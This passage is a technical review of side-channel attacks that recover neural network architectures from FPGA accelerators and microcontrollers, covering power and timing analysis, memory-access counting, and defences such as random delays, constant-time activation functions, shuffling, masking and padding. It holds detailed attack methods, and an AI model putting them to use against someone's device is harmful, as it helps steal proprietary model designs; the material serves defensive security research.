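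The LeNet test was also narrow, because all 100 traces came from the network's first convolutional and pooling layers. An accuracy of 100% for kernel size therefore means that the classifier gave the same correct answer 100 times. It doesn't show that the classifier would be right about other layers, including LeNet's later ones. LeNet was not one of the profiling networks, but like them it is a small digit classifier, and it ran on the same kind of hardware. Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on much larger networks because they consist of the same building blocks, but they didn't test any.

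However, an attacker can combine several traces. If the classifier for max and average pooling is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five traces would be wrong only about once in 860 attempts. Repeating the measurement would not help if the classifier misclassified a particular layer every time.

The oscilloscope's memory was too small to record a complete run at 2 billion samples a second, so Gupta and colleagues ran the same network repeatedly and recorded a later part each time. The attacker therefore also needs a trigger that marks the same point in every run. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could locate the layers automatically, by template matching or with another trained classifier, because the large peaks appear in repeatable positions.

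An attacker with a circuit on the same FPGA might not need the oscilloscope. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which Yan and colleagues recorded a trace of NVDLA with a time-to-digital converter, then converted it into another sequence, much as a program translates a sentence. According to Gupta and colleagues, the attack recovered sizes in less detail and reported no results for stride or padding.

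## What changes when the FPGA runs all layers at once?

A dataflow accelerator has separate hardware for each layer, so it doesn't pause between layers as NVDLA does. FINN, an open-source framework from the FPGA maker Xilinx, turns a trained network into such an accelerator. Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016) explain in *FINN* that each layer's circuit sends its results straight to the next, which starts work as soon as the first results arrive. The first layer can take in a new image once it has finished with the previous one.

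When images arrive in a steady stream, every layer is busy with a different image. *Benchmarking Quantized Neural Networks on FPGAs with FINN* (2021) describes each layer in such a design as "always running". The power trace at any moment reflects the sum of all the layers' currents, and no quiet stretch separates one layer from the next.

### How many passes a layer needs

FINN builds a convolutional or fully connected layer from a number of parallel units. Each unit works on one neuron (or one filter) at a time and multiplies several inputs by their weights in the same clock cycle. The designer chooses how many units a layer gets and how many inputs each unit handles at once, and these choices make up the layer's folding. A layer that is too large for its hardware needs several passes, one per clock cycle:

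passes = (C_out / parallel neurons) × (K² × C_in / parallel inputs) × output pixels

For a fully connected layer, K and the number of output pixels are both 1. Suppose a convolution has 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, 16 input channels and an 8 by 8 output. If the hardware computes four filters in parallel and reads 16 inputs at a time, the layer needs (16/4) × (400/16) × 64 = 6,400 passes, which take 64 microseconds at 100 MHz.

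The formula gives the duration of a known layer, but an observer has to work backwards from duration to size. Suppose two fully connected layers have the same inputs, and each unit handles all the inputs in one pass. A layer of 64 neurons on 16 units and a layer of 16 neurons on 4 units both need 4 passes. They take the same time, so an observer can't tell them apart without first finding the folding.

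Once the folding is known, an observer can calculate a layer's neuron count more exactly than on NVDLA, where timing alone gives only a range. FINN's *Folding Factor Constraints* requires the number of parallel neurons to divide the total evenly, so four passes on 16 units mean exactly 64 neurons. But if the designer has padded a layer with dummy weights to make the division work, the observer would calculate the padded size.

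*FINN-R* (Blott, Preusser and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the framework, adds a third setting that computes several output pixels at once, which further reduces the number of passes. Its dataflow accelerators reached 75% to 99% of the predicted speed, so a real network can take up to a third longer per image than the formula predicts. FINN-R can also build accelerators that run several layers in turn on the same hardware. On a large cloud FPGA, Blott and colleagues gave every layer of an object detector its own circuit, but on a small PYNQ-Z1 board the same network's layers had to share hardware. An attacker who knows only that a device uses FINN therefore doesn't know which kind of trace to expect.

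### Layers that take equally long

On a microcontroller, a layer with more MACs usually takes longer. Umuroglu and colleagues designed FINN to remove this difference. The slowest layer limits the throughput of the whole pipeline, so extra hardware in any other layer would be wasted. They therefore give each layer enough hardware to finish in roughly the same number of cycles. Blott and colleagues automated this step with a tool that starts with minimal hardware and repeatedly adds more to the slowest layer until the FPGA is full.

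One network that Umuroglu and colleagues built shows how well this hides a layer's size. Its first convolution needs about 1.6 million MACs per image and takes 8,100 cycles. The second needs 28.9 million, almost 19 times as many, but takes only 7,056 cycles because it has far more multipliers.

Whole networks can match in speed too. Umuroglu and colleagues built two perceptrons for recognising handwritten digits, both with three hidden layers, and set the folding of each to reach at least 9,000 images per second at 200 MHz:

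| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each hidden layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Cycles for each layer | 12,544; 16,384; 16,384; 2,560 | 13,312; 16,384; 16,384; 10,240 |
| Images per second | 12,200 | 12,200 |
| Time for one image to pass through | 240 µs | 282 µs |
| Power drawn by the FPGA | 0.4 W | 0.8 W |

In steady state, both accelerators finish an image every 82 microseconds, the time their slowest layers need for 16,384 passes. An observer who measured only this interval could not tell 256 neurons per layer from 1,024. The interval also depends on how much of the network's computation the hardware does in parallel. With more parallel hardware, the smaller perceptron processed 12.4 million images per second, about a thousand times its rate at 82 microseconds per image.

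The power readings differ because the larger network has more multipliers working at once. But a delay sensor measures voltage changes relative to its own calibration, not watts, so an attacker would need reference measurements to interpret its readings. Two networks with different layers could also draw the same total power.

### The trace while the pipeline fills

Layer boundaries are easiest to find just after the accelerator starts, when most of its layers are still empty, because the layers process a single image almost entirely one after another. The times in the table imply this. The smaller perceptron's four layers take 47,872 cycles in total, or 239 microseconds, and the measured time for one image is 240 microseconds. For the larger perceptron, the total and the measured time are both 282 microseconds. This order makes sense for fully connected layers, because no neuron can finish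 its sum before it has received every output of the previous layer.

If images keep arriving, the first layer processes the second image while the second layer processes the first image, and so on. The power should therefore rise in steps as each layer starts. In the smaller perceptron, the second layer would start the bulk of its work after about 63 microseconds and the third after another 82. After the last image enters, the layers should go idle in the same order. These are predictions from the cycle counts, not measurements from a trace.

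Convolutional layers overlap more, so the steps would be less clear. Blott and colleagues explain that a convolution has to store only as many rows of its input as the kernel is high, plus one for new data. It can therefore start computing long before the previous layer has finished the image.

How often an attacker sees this phase depends on the product. An accelerator that analyses continuous video may fill its pipeline once and then run for hours. A camera that classifies one picture whenever something moves would start with an empty pipeline every time, and its trace would resemble that of a layer-by-layer accelerator. The attacker would still need to detect the start, for example with a circuit like the one Luo and colleagues built to monitor their sensor.

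### Recovering the folding

In *Reverse Engineering Neural Network Folding with Remote FPGA Power Analysis*, Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori (2022) addressed the problem of unknown folding. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), they recorded traces from the victim with delay sensors on the same FPGA and compared them with profiles of known accelerators. Lomet and colleagues, whose attack builds on the 2022 work, explain that it determined the number of parallel neurons in a FINN layer as a step towards counting the neurons in fully connected layers.

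To compare the traces, Meyers and colleagues calculated many statistics for each one with a program called tsfresh, then trained a classifier on the ten most useful. The attacker could not see the network's inputs or outputs, but knew the framework, the network and the possible configurations. There was also fairly little noise, as the pipeline was not yet full and activity on the neighbouring processor did not disturb the traces.

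Lomet and colleagues removed both of these advantages. Their victim ran on a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board whose chip combines an FPGA with a dual-core Arm processor, and the processor ran Linux and a web-based programming environment throughout. The network was a digit classifier with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Lomet and colleagues built it in eight versions, combining four levels of parallelism (1×, 2×, 4× and 8×) with two bit widths, 4 and 6 bits per number. They call the level of parallelism the folding factor, so a higher factor means more units and fewer passes. (Umuroglu and colleagues use "fold" for the number of passes, which runs the other way.)

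A delay sensor with 128 stages took one reading per clock cycle, at 100 MHz. Lomet and colleagues recorded 800 traces of each version with random input images, 6,400 in total, and used 5,120 of them for training and 1,280 for testing. The attack then worked as follows:

1. Discard the first 258,000 readings, by which time the pipeline is full even in the slowest version.
2. Keep the next 129,000 readings, or 1.29 milliseconds, which is how long the slowest layer of the slowest version takes for one image.
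3. Subtract the trace's mean, to remove differences that come from the sensor's automatic calibration.
4. Reduce the 129,000 readings to at most 50 numbers by principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of readings that vary most from trace to trace.
5. Pass these numbers to two classifiers, one for the folding factor and one for the bit width.

The method works because the trace contains a repeating pattern whose frequency is proportional to the folding factor. An accelerator with eight times the parallelism processes images eight times as fast, so the pattern repeats eight times as often in the same window. This difference is visible in an average of 800 traces, and the classifiers can detect it even in a single trace, where noise makes it impossible to see.

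Lomet and colleagues tried two simple classifiers. One, k-nearest neighbours, assigns a trace to the version most common among the 13 training traces that resemble it most. The other, a random forest, takes a vote among 400 decision trees. For comparison, they also ran both on statistics from tsfresh. These are the average accuracies over the eight versions, calculated from their results for each one:

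| Method | Traces averaged | Folding factor | Bit width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, tsfresh | 1 | 86.5% | 95.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, principal components | 1 | 98.0% | 85.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, principal components | 4 | 100% | 93.6% |
| Random forest, tsfresh | 1 | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Random forest, principal components | 1 | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Random forest, principal components | 4 | 100% | 99.9% |

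The reported accuracy of over 95% from a single trace is an average across two tasks, recovering bit width and recovering folding. For the random forest, that average is 96.7%. Bit width was harder to recover than folding, even though a random guess would be right half the time for bit width and a quarter of the time for folding. The weakest result was 82.7%, for the bit width of the slowest 4-bit version. The older tsfresh method was better at recognising bit widths from one trace, but was no longer better when Lomet and colleagues averaged four traces.

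Averaging four traces halves random noise, and the traces could come from different inputs, as on the VTA. With four traces, the random forest was right 99.96% of the time across both tasks, which Lomet and colleagues call full recovery.

Principal component analysis was also much faster. Preparing the random forest took about 20 seconds, compared with 4.6 hours with tsfresh. Identifying a version from one recorded trace took 0.42 seconds, compared with 111 seconds with tsfresh. With four traces, principal component analysis took 0.79 seconds. The speed matters more for trying out other parameters than for a single attack, since someone stealing a design can wait two minutes.

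Lomet and colleagues discard the start of each trace because a remote attacker would be unlikely to catch it. But all their recordings began when the accelerator started, and they cut each one at the same place, so the remaining windows all begin at the same point in the accelerator's work. An attacker who started recording at a random moment would get windows that begin anywhere in the repeating pattern, and might have to align them before using principal component analysis, which compares traces reading by reading.

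### Identifying a configuration is easier than discovering an architecture

This attacker already knows the framework, the victim's network and all eight candidate versions, which have the same five layers with the same numbers of filters and neurons. The classifiers reveal how the designer implemented that network, but nothing new about its layers. The experiment is strong evidence that folding and bit width leak, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover an unknown architecture from a FINN accelerator.

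The eight versions are a small sample of the possible designs, even for this one network. Lomet and colleagues used the same folding factor in every layer, but FINN lets the designer choose it separately for each. FINN's current rules would allow 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 parallel neurons in each of the four layers with 16 filters or neurons, and 1, 2, 5 or 10 in the output layer. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 2,500 combinations, before counting the choice of parallel inputs. A designer who balances the layers would consider only some of these, but profiling even a few hundred would be a lot of work because each needs its own circuit and recordings.

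Using the same factor for every layer probably also made the pattern easier to recognise. The second convolution needs 409,600 MACs per image, while the two fully connected layers need 256 and 160. With similar hardware, the small layers would finish almost immediately and then wait, so the trace would mostly reflect one or two large layers. In a balanced accelerator, more layers would be active throughout, and their patterns would overlap.

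An attacker who knew the folding of an unfamiliar network would still need the number of passes for each layer. In steady state, the repeating pattern gives this number only for the slowest layer. The attacker would have to get the numbers for the other layers from the filling phase or from finer features of the trace. The attacker could then use the folding to convert each layer's duration into a number of MACs, but different combinations of kernel size and number of filters could still produce the same number, as on a microcontroller.

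### Binarised networks

FINN originally targeted binarised networks, in which every weight and every value passed between layers is either −1 or +1. Each multiplication then needs only one logic gate, and the hardware adds up the products by counting 1 bits. Umuroglu and colleagues also merge batch normalisation and the activation function into one comparison with a threshold. Such a layer always outputs the sign of its shifted total, so an observer has no activation function left to identify.

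Yli-Mäyry, Ito and colleagues (2021) attacked networks of this type in *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*. In their overview of attacks on FPGAs, Lomet and colleagues list the attack as recovering both a network's layers and its weights. Their own attack is less ambitious and recovers neither.

However, a result on binarised networks may not carry over to other networks. Etim and colleagues point out that binary weights produce particularly strong and distinct power signatures. They were discussing an attack that recovers input images, but the point could also apply to reading a network's architecture.

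### Counting memory accesses instead of measuring power

"Dataflow" can also mean that an accelerator passes data directly between neighbouring multipliers, as in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023). The accelerators in that paper still run one layer at a time. The attacker uses a hidden circuit in the accelerator or a probe on its wiring to count how often the multipliers read weights and inputs from a shared buffer and write results back. The attack doesn't involve measuring power.

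These counts are exact, so the attacker can treat them as equations. In one type of accelerator, each weight stays in its multiplier until the layer no longer needs it, so the hardware reads every weight exactly once:

weight reads = K² × C_in × C_out

Weerasena and Mishra work through the second convolution of AlexNet on an accelerator with four rows of 12 multipliers. The layer reads 614,400 weights and has 96 input channels, which leaves K² × C_out = 6,400. Nine combinations in their list fit, including 4 by 4 kernels with 400 filters, 5 by 5 with 256, and 10 by 10 with 64. The attacker then eliminates candidates using the first 27 cycles:

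- Ten of the 12 multipliers in each row are active. The accelerator only loads complete kernel rows, so kernel widths of 4 and 8 are impossible because they don't divide 10.
- Each row of multipliers needs two new inputs in the second cycle. For a 2 by 2 kernel, this would mean a stride of one third of a pixel.
- The output is 27 pixels wide. Kernels of 10 by 10 or larger would need half a pixel of padding somewhere to produce that width.

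Only the 5 by 5 kernel with 256 filters, a stride of 1 and a padding of 2 remains. Its predicted output of 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 values also matches the number of results the attacker counts.

The same approach recovered only the correct structure for each of four networks: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and the object detector YOLOv2. An earlier attack that used only main-memory traffic had left 24 possible structures for AlexNet. Weerasena and Mishra tested six accelerator designs in a simulator and built two of them on a small FPGA, repeating each experiment ten times.

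Unlike the classifiers of Lomet and colleagues, this method doesn't need a list of candidate networks, but the attacker needs to know the accelerator's design and the input image's size, and assumes that every hidden layer uses ReLU. The method also needs counts from inside the chip, which a power trace doesn't supply. It would also be hard to apply to FINN, which stores each layer's weights in small memories next to its multipliers, so no shared buffer carries every layer's weights.

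## Can activation functions be made to take the same time?

On a microcontroller that runs ordinary floating-point code, the time an activation function takes often reveals which function it is. A programmer can try to hide this by adding random delays, or can rewrite the functions to all take the same number of clock cycles.

### Random delays

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of random delays on a Cortex-M4 running at 7 MHz. Each time the chip evaluated an activation function, it waited for a random time drawn from a normal distribution. The delay had to be long enough for a fast function to sometimes take as long as a slow one, and it had to vary enough to blur the clusters of running times that different inputs produce.

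To the eye, this works. Without delays, the times for 2,000 random inputs form clearly different patterns for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. With delays, they scatter over the same range, from about 3 to 10 milliseconds, and look alike. But the averages, here in milliseconds, still differ:

| Activation function | Mean without delays | Mean with delays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
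| Sigmoid | 0.45 | 6.72 | 6.27 |
| Tanh | 0.52 | 6.81 | 6.29 |

The average delay is almost the same for all three functions, so it raises the averages together and leaves the gaps between them nearly unchanged. An attacker who measures an average precisely enough can still identify the function. (Breier and colleagues say they chose an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, but their results imply about 6.3.)

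They tested the protection with a t-test, which compares the averages x̄ and ȳ of two groups of n measurements each:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(σₓ²/n + σᵧ²/n)

The test compared 5,000 runs with a fixed input to 5,000 runs with random inputs. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. All three functions leaked without delays and passed with them. However, both groups ran the same function in each test, so the results show whether timing reveals the input, not which function ran.

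ReLU and sigmoid, by contrast, probably do differ measurably in timing. The range of the published times suggests a standard deviation of about 1 millisecond, so comparing 2,000 timings of each function would give a t-statistic of about 13. This is an estimate from the published figures, and Breier and colleagues did not run the test themselves.

Their estimate of the slowdown also depends on the network they chose, VGG-19, an image classifier in which each output neuron has 4,096 inputs. The multiplications and additions for one such neuron take more than 90 milliseconds on this chip, so the delay adds only about 3% to 11% to the total time. Networks on microcontrollers are usually much smaller. At the same speed, a ReLU neuron with 20 inputs would take about 0.5 milliseconds without the delay and 6.8 milliseconds with it, or 14 times as long.

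### Identifying the function despite the delays

The four researchers who wrote the 2023 paper all later helped to break this defence. With three others, they tested similar delays on a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz, again chosen so that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh looked alike in a plot. In the resulting paper, Tyvodar and colleagues still identify the functions with a template attack.

The attacker begins by profiling. Tyvodar and colleagues timed 10,000 runs of each delayed function, with random inputs between −8 and 8, and summarised the times by their mean μ and variance σ²:

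| Activation function | Mean (µs) | Variance (µs²) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.964 | 20.346 |
| Sigmoid | 12.380 | 20.575 |
| Tanh | 14.520 | 20.645 |

The attacker then collects timings t₁, t₂, …, tₙ from the unknown function and calculates a score for each candidate c:

Λ(c) = −Σ [ln σ_c² + (tᵢ − μ_c)² / σ_c²]

If running times follow a normal distribution, the candidate with the highest score is the one most likely to have produced these timings. A timing far from a candidate's mean lowers its score. Because the three variances are almost equal, the method amounts to averaging the timings and choosing the function with the nearest mean. An average below 11.2 microseconds suggests ReLU, and one above 13.5 microseconds suggests tanh.

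For each of the three functions, the correct score separated from the others after about 2,000 measurements. The templates suggest that an attacker needs far fewer. The standard deviation of a single timing is about 4.5 microseconds, so one timing would distinguish two neighbouring functions correctly only about 60% of the time. But the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of timings. If two means lie a distance d apart, an attacker who wants to be right 99% of the time needs about

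n = (2 × 2.33 × σ / d)²

timings. This gives 76 for ReLU and sigmoid, and 98 for sigmoid and tanh. These numbers are arithmetic from the templates, not measurements, and they assume that the timings are independent. The figure of 2,000 probably describes when the scores become easy to tell apart in a plot. After 100 timings, the correct score should lead by only about 22 points, which is hard to see on an axis that covers thousands.

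An attacker may need fewer than a hundred runs to collect a hundred timings, because the neurons in a layer usually share an activation function and each inference gives one timing per neuron. A layer of 200 neurons would give 200 timings in a single run, provided the attacker can find where each activation begins and ends and has profiled the same delays on a similar device.

Longer delays make the attack harder, but they also make the activation function much slower. To make the attacker collect 100 times as many timings, the designer has to make the delays vary ten times as much. Because a delay can't be negative, the average delay would also have to rise about tenfold. The average was already 9.8 microseconds in this experiment, compared with 0.14 for an unprotected ReLU.

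### Code that always takes the same number of cycles

Tyvodar and colleagues then rewrote the functions so that the chip follows the same sequence of instructions for every input. Besides ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, their design covers two smoother alternatives to ReLU. Swish multiplies its input x by the sigmoid of x, and GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. The design works as follows:

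1. **Approximate tanh with a fixed formula.** The chip calculates a ratio of two polynomials, known as a Padé approximation:

   R(x) = x × (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

This takes the same additions, multiplications and single division for any x, with no exponential.
2. **Reuse the formula for the other functions.** Sigmoid is approximately ½ + ½R(x/2), and Swish is x times that. GELU is approximately (x/2) × (1 + R(0.798 × (x + 0.0447x³))).
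3. **Cut off large inputs.** For large x, R(x) keeps growing while tanh levels off at 1. The code therefore returns 1 for x above 4.97 and −1 for x below −4.97, the points where the formula's error equals the error of rounding to ±1. The cut-off is 9.94 for sigmoid, 3.6 for GELU and 8 for Swish.
4. **Choose the result with a bit mask.** The code prepares both possible results instead of branching at the cut-off. It turns the comparison into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros, then uses a bitwise AND to combine one result with the mask and the other with the mask's inverse. This makes one of them zero, and a bitwise OR merges the two.
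5. **Add dummy arithmetic to ReLU.** ReLU needs none of this work, so the chip also carries out calculations from the tanh formula that don't affect the result. A few instructions that do nothing fill the remaining cycles.

In the first test, Tyvodar and colleagues ran ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on 1,601 inputs from −8 to 8, five times each, and every run took 88 cycles. In the second test, they ran all five functions on the whole numbers from −500 to 500, and every run took 108 cycles. Because every run within a test took the same time, the template attack can't use timing to tell the functions apart.

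### What the equal times cost

An early version of *CSI NN*, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), called functions such as sigmoid and tanh difficult to implement in constant time and warned that doing so might slow them down substantially. On the Cortex-M4 they became faster, because the fixed formula replaces the library's slow exponential. The table gives clock cycles, with averages for the original code:

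| Activation function | First test, original | First test, protected | Second test, original | Second test, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 | 88 | 9 | 108 |
| Sigmoid | 221 | 88 | 161 | 108 |
| Tanh | 403 | 88 | 157 | 108 |
| GELU | – | – | 103 | 108 |
| Swish | – | – | 174 | 108 |

The time the design saves depends on the code it replaces. The original tanh took about 403 cycles in the first test but never more than 225 in the second, even though both tests included the whole numbers from −8 to 8. Tyvodar and colleagues don't explain this. The two tests may have used different builds of the original code.

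Most of the added time falls on ReLU. In the CIFAR-10 network of Lai and colleagues, ReLU processes about 45,000 values and takes 0.4 milliseconds. At 108 cycles per value it would take 22.5 milliseconds, and a complete run would take over a fifth longer. This large slowdown adds little protection, because the compiled ReLU in these tests already took the same time for positive and negative inputs. The extra cycles only hide that the function is ReLU, which an attacker could guess anyway because it is the most common choice.

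The approximations are accurate. Between −8 and 8, the largest error was 0.0001 for tanh and less than 0.00001 for sigmoid. In the second test, it was 0.0004 for GELU and 0.0011 for Swish.

The last two figures are slightly too low, because the second test used only whole numbers and the errors peak just past the cut-offs. For an input just above 8, the code returns the input itself, which is 0.0027 higher than the true value of Swish. For GELU, the error just above 3.6 is about 0.0006. Errors this small are unlikely to change many classifications, but Tyvodar and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of a complete network.

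### Equal times can still produce different traces

An observer with a probe or a resistor can measure more than how long a function takes. Maji and colleagues built a constant-time ReLU, similar to the one in CMSIS-NN, using a mask made from the sign bit. The mask is all ones for a positive number and all zeros for a negative one. They compared power traces for positive and negative inputs with a t-test and detected a difference after about 25 measurements.

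The masks in the newer design could leak in the same way. They would reveal whether an input lies beyond the cut-off, which is information about the neuron's value that only indirectly identifies its function. The cut-off is 4.97 for tanh and 9.94 for sigmoid, so an attacker who had recovered a layer's weights could calculate each neuron's total and look for the total at which the power draw changes.

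The order of operations might also identify the function. Takatoi and colleagues argue that dummy instructions can equalise running times but that the actual operations remain visible in an electromagnetic trace. For example, the trace would show a short ReLU followed by a long row of empty instructions. Tyvodar and colleagues avoid this by giving ReLU real arithmetic, so its trace should more closely resemble those of the other functions. The five functions still don't run identical code, since GELU has to calculate x³ before it applies the tanh formula, a step sigmoid doesn't need.

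Nobody has shown that these differences are large enough to read. Tyvodar and colleagues say they did not study power and electromagnetic emissions "in the same depth" as timing. The evidence is strong that the design stops timing attacks on this chip, but it doesn't show that it stops simple power analysis.

### The compiler can undo the protection

The programmer writes the design in C++, but a compiler decides which instructions the chip runs, so the same expression can take constant time in one function and varying time in another. Tyvodar and colleagues' ReLU uses the ordinary C++ expression for choosing between two values, and its running time stayed constant. When they used the same expression for the cut-offs of the other functions, the running time varied with the input, so they switched to explicit masks.

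They inspected the compiled code and found that the masks survived at three common optimisation levels. They warn against debug builds, which switch optimisation off, and against link-time optimisation, in which the compiler rearranges code across the whole program. They also list as a limitation that cycle counts and constant timing may depend on the processor, the compiler and its settings.

Experience with cryptographic software suggests taking these warnings seriously. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two compilers, GCC and LLVM. In 429 of the 5,716 compiled programs (7.5%), the compiler had probably introduced at least one branch or similar change of path that depended on a secret. LLVM in particular detects when a mask only chooses between two values, and may replace it with faster code.

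When optimising for size on ARMv7, the generation of Arm processors that includes the Cortex-M4, two LLVM versions turned one such mask into a choice between two memory addresses. This might not affect timing much on a chip without a conventional cache. On two other types of processor, LLVM turned the same source code into a branch. Tyvodar and colleagues used GCC, which Schneider and colleagues found made fewer of these replacements, but still some.

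The protected ReLU is more vulnerable to compiler changes than the other functions because it has no mask. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) notes that a compiler may translate the kind of expression this ReLU uses into either a conditional instruction or a branch. A new compiler version could therefore bring back the timing difference even if the source code doesn't change.

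Compiler developers are working on a built-in function to fix this, which would choose between two values in constant time at every optimisation level. The security company Trail of Bits describes it in *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). On ARMv7 the function also produces a mask, but the optimiser has to leave this one unchanged. The function was still under review in December 2025, and LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) records a failed test of it in May 2026.

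Until compilers offer such a guarantee, developers have to check the finished program. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes using a timing analyser to compare the shortest and longest possible running times of the compiled code, and a t-test to look for differences in real measurements.

### Chips without a floating-point unit, and softmax

The design also relies on the Cortex-M4's floating-point unit. An ATmega328P or a Cortex-M0+ would do each multiplication in the tanh formula in software, so even with a fixed sequence of operations, the running time would depend on the values being multiplied.

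Maji and colleagues make multiplication take constant time by scaling all the numbers in a layer to a common exponent and storing them as 24-bit fixed-point numbers. On the ATmega328P, this roughly doubled the time for a multiplication but made additions simpler, so a series of 25 multiply-accumulate operations slowed down by a smaller factor.

Neither the random delays nor the constant-time design covers softmax. Breier and colleagues left it out because networks rarely use it anywhere but the output layer. It also reveals the most there, because an observer who can recognise its repeated exponentials can count the network's classes. A constant-time exponential would make each repetition take the same time but would not change the number of repetitions. To hide the number of classes, the designer would have to add dummy outputs.

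Tyvodar and colleagues tested single functions, not a complete network, and describe their code as a building block for a protected network. If a network computes its neurons in plain loops, an activation would still follow each neuron's multiplications. An activation that always takes 108 cycles might even be easier to find in a trace than an ordinary ReLU, and an observer who finds every activation can count the neurons.

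## Can the number of layers and neurons be hidden?

Constant-time activation functions don't stop an attacker from counting neurons, and neither do most defences for weights. These defences mainly target correlation power analysis, which compares the same multiplication across many traces. They therefore change when the chip performs each multiplication or which numbers it multiplies, but an attacker can count neurons without knowing either.

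### Shuffling

Shuffling runs a neuron's multiplications in a new random order at each inference. The sum stays the same, but the multiplication for a given weight no longer appears at a fixed point in the trace. Programs usually choose the order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list backwards and swaps each entry with a random one at or before its position. Ganesan and colleagues broke this version of shuffling by exploiting the division used to choose each random entry. The division's power draw reveals enough for an attacker to put the pieces of the trace back in their original order.

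Puškáč and colleagues disguised the division with secret random factors and tested the result on their small perceptron on a Cortex-M4. A correlation attack found a weight in the unprotected network within a few hundred traces, but in the protected network it found only the weight's sign, even with 50,000 traces. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run.

The architecture stayed visible because a new order doesn't change the number of operations. Puškáč and colleagues acknowledge this and say they designed the method only to protect weights. Shuffling the neurons within a layer doesn't help either, because they all perform the same number of multiplications.

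Shuffling interferes with the correlation test that Batina and colleagues used to find layer boundaries, but an observer can still find most boundaries by counting the multiplications in each neuron.

The shuffling code could add a clue to the layer sizes. Before each inference, the program shuffles a separate list for every layer, and a list of N inputs takes N − 1 swaps. This perceptron's layers take 7, 5 and 4 inputs, so the trace should contain runs of 6, 4 and 3 swaps, although this prediction is based on the algorithm and not on a measurement.

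### Permuting loops in hardware

A processor can also do the shuffling itself. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) modifies Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, to do this. The program tells the core how many times a loop will run, and the core picks a random starting point and shuffles the iterations within small blocks. With 16 iterations and blocks of four, it might run iterations 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on until it has covered all 16.

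An attacker could recover each of 16 weights from the unprotected core within about 1,100 traces. On the protected core, an attacker who started without knowing any weights found only the first, even with a million traces. The protection needs 4% to 6% more look-up tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, and adds almost no running time.

Permuting a loop's iterations adds little time because the loop contains the same number of instructions and runs just as often. For the same reason, an observer can still count the iterations. The core can permute up to three nested loops, but not the loop over layers, because each layer needs the previous layer's results. Narkthong and Xu name the architecture as one of the secrets at risk, but they tested only the recovery of weights.

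*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) describes an earlier core that shuffles individual instructions instead. The core holds up to four in a buffer and randomly picks one that doesn't depend on the others. Neural network inference took up to 26% longer with a buffer of four. Like loop permutation, this changes the order of the program's instructions but not their number.

### Masking

Masking hides the numbers themselves. To protect an input x, the chip draws a random number r, splits x into the shares r and x − r, and multiplies each share by the weight w:

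w × x = w × r + w × (x − r)

Neither share reveals x on its own, and r changes at every inference. On a microcontroller, a neuron with 6 inputs would now perform 12 multiplications. An observer who knows that the program uses two shares can halve the count to get the number of inputs.

Masking also adds running time and circuitry, especially for activation functions, which a chip can't calculate separately for each share. Puškáč and colleagues cite an FPGA design that took twice as long as the unprotected version and needed 2.7 times as many look-up tables. For a later design that masks a whole network, they give a running time 3.5 times the original, while Narkthong and Xu give an increase of 3.5%. Both say the circuit's area grew 5.9-fold. Narkthong and Xu also say this design protects the architecture, but masking the values would not by itself change the number of neurons or layers.

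### Padding every layer to a fixed size

To hide a count, the chip has to do extra work. A designer could add dummy neurons until every hidden layer has the same width. For a network with 4 inputs, hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons and 3 outputs, padding the hidden layers to 8 nearly doubles the number of multiplications:

| Layer | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
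| Second hidden layer | 6 × 5 = 30 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Third hidden layer | 5 × 5 = 25 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Output layer | 5 × 3 = 15 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Total | 94 | 184 |

Widening a layer increases computation quickly because it also gives each neuron in the next layer more inputs. In the CIFAR-10 network of Lai and colleagues, increasing the first two convolutions from 32 to 64 filters, to match the third, would raise the number of multiplications in the convolutional layers from 12.3 to 37.7 million.

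Padding can add much less time on parallel hardware. On the smallest NVDLA accelerator, a layer with 20 filters leaves four of the eight units idle in its last batch. Running dummy filters on those units would add no time to that layer and would hide the drop in power that reveals the exact number of filters. The next layer would still have more input channels to process.

Hiding the number of layers requires dummy layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. In a network that uses ReLU, each neuron in a dummy layer can multiply a different input by 1 and the rest by 0. The dummy layer's own ReLU then has no effect, because the previous ReLU has already removed all negative values. One dummy layer of 8 neurons would add 64 multiplications to the padded network, bringing the total to 248.

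Padding still reveals an upper bound on the width of each layer. An observer who sees three hidden layers of 8 neurons knows that none has more than 8 real neurons, which leaves 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible combinations of widths. But an attacker who only wants to train a substitute doesn't need the right combination, because a network with 8 neurons per layer can compute anything the smaller one can.

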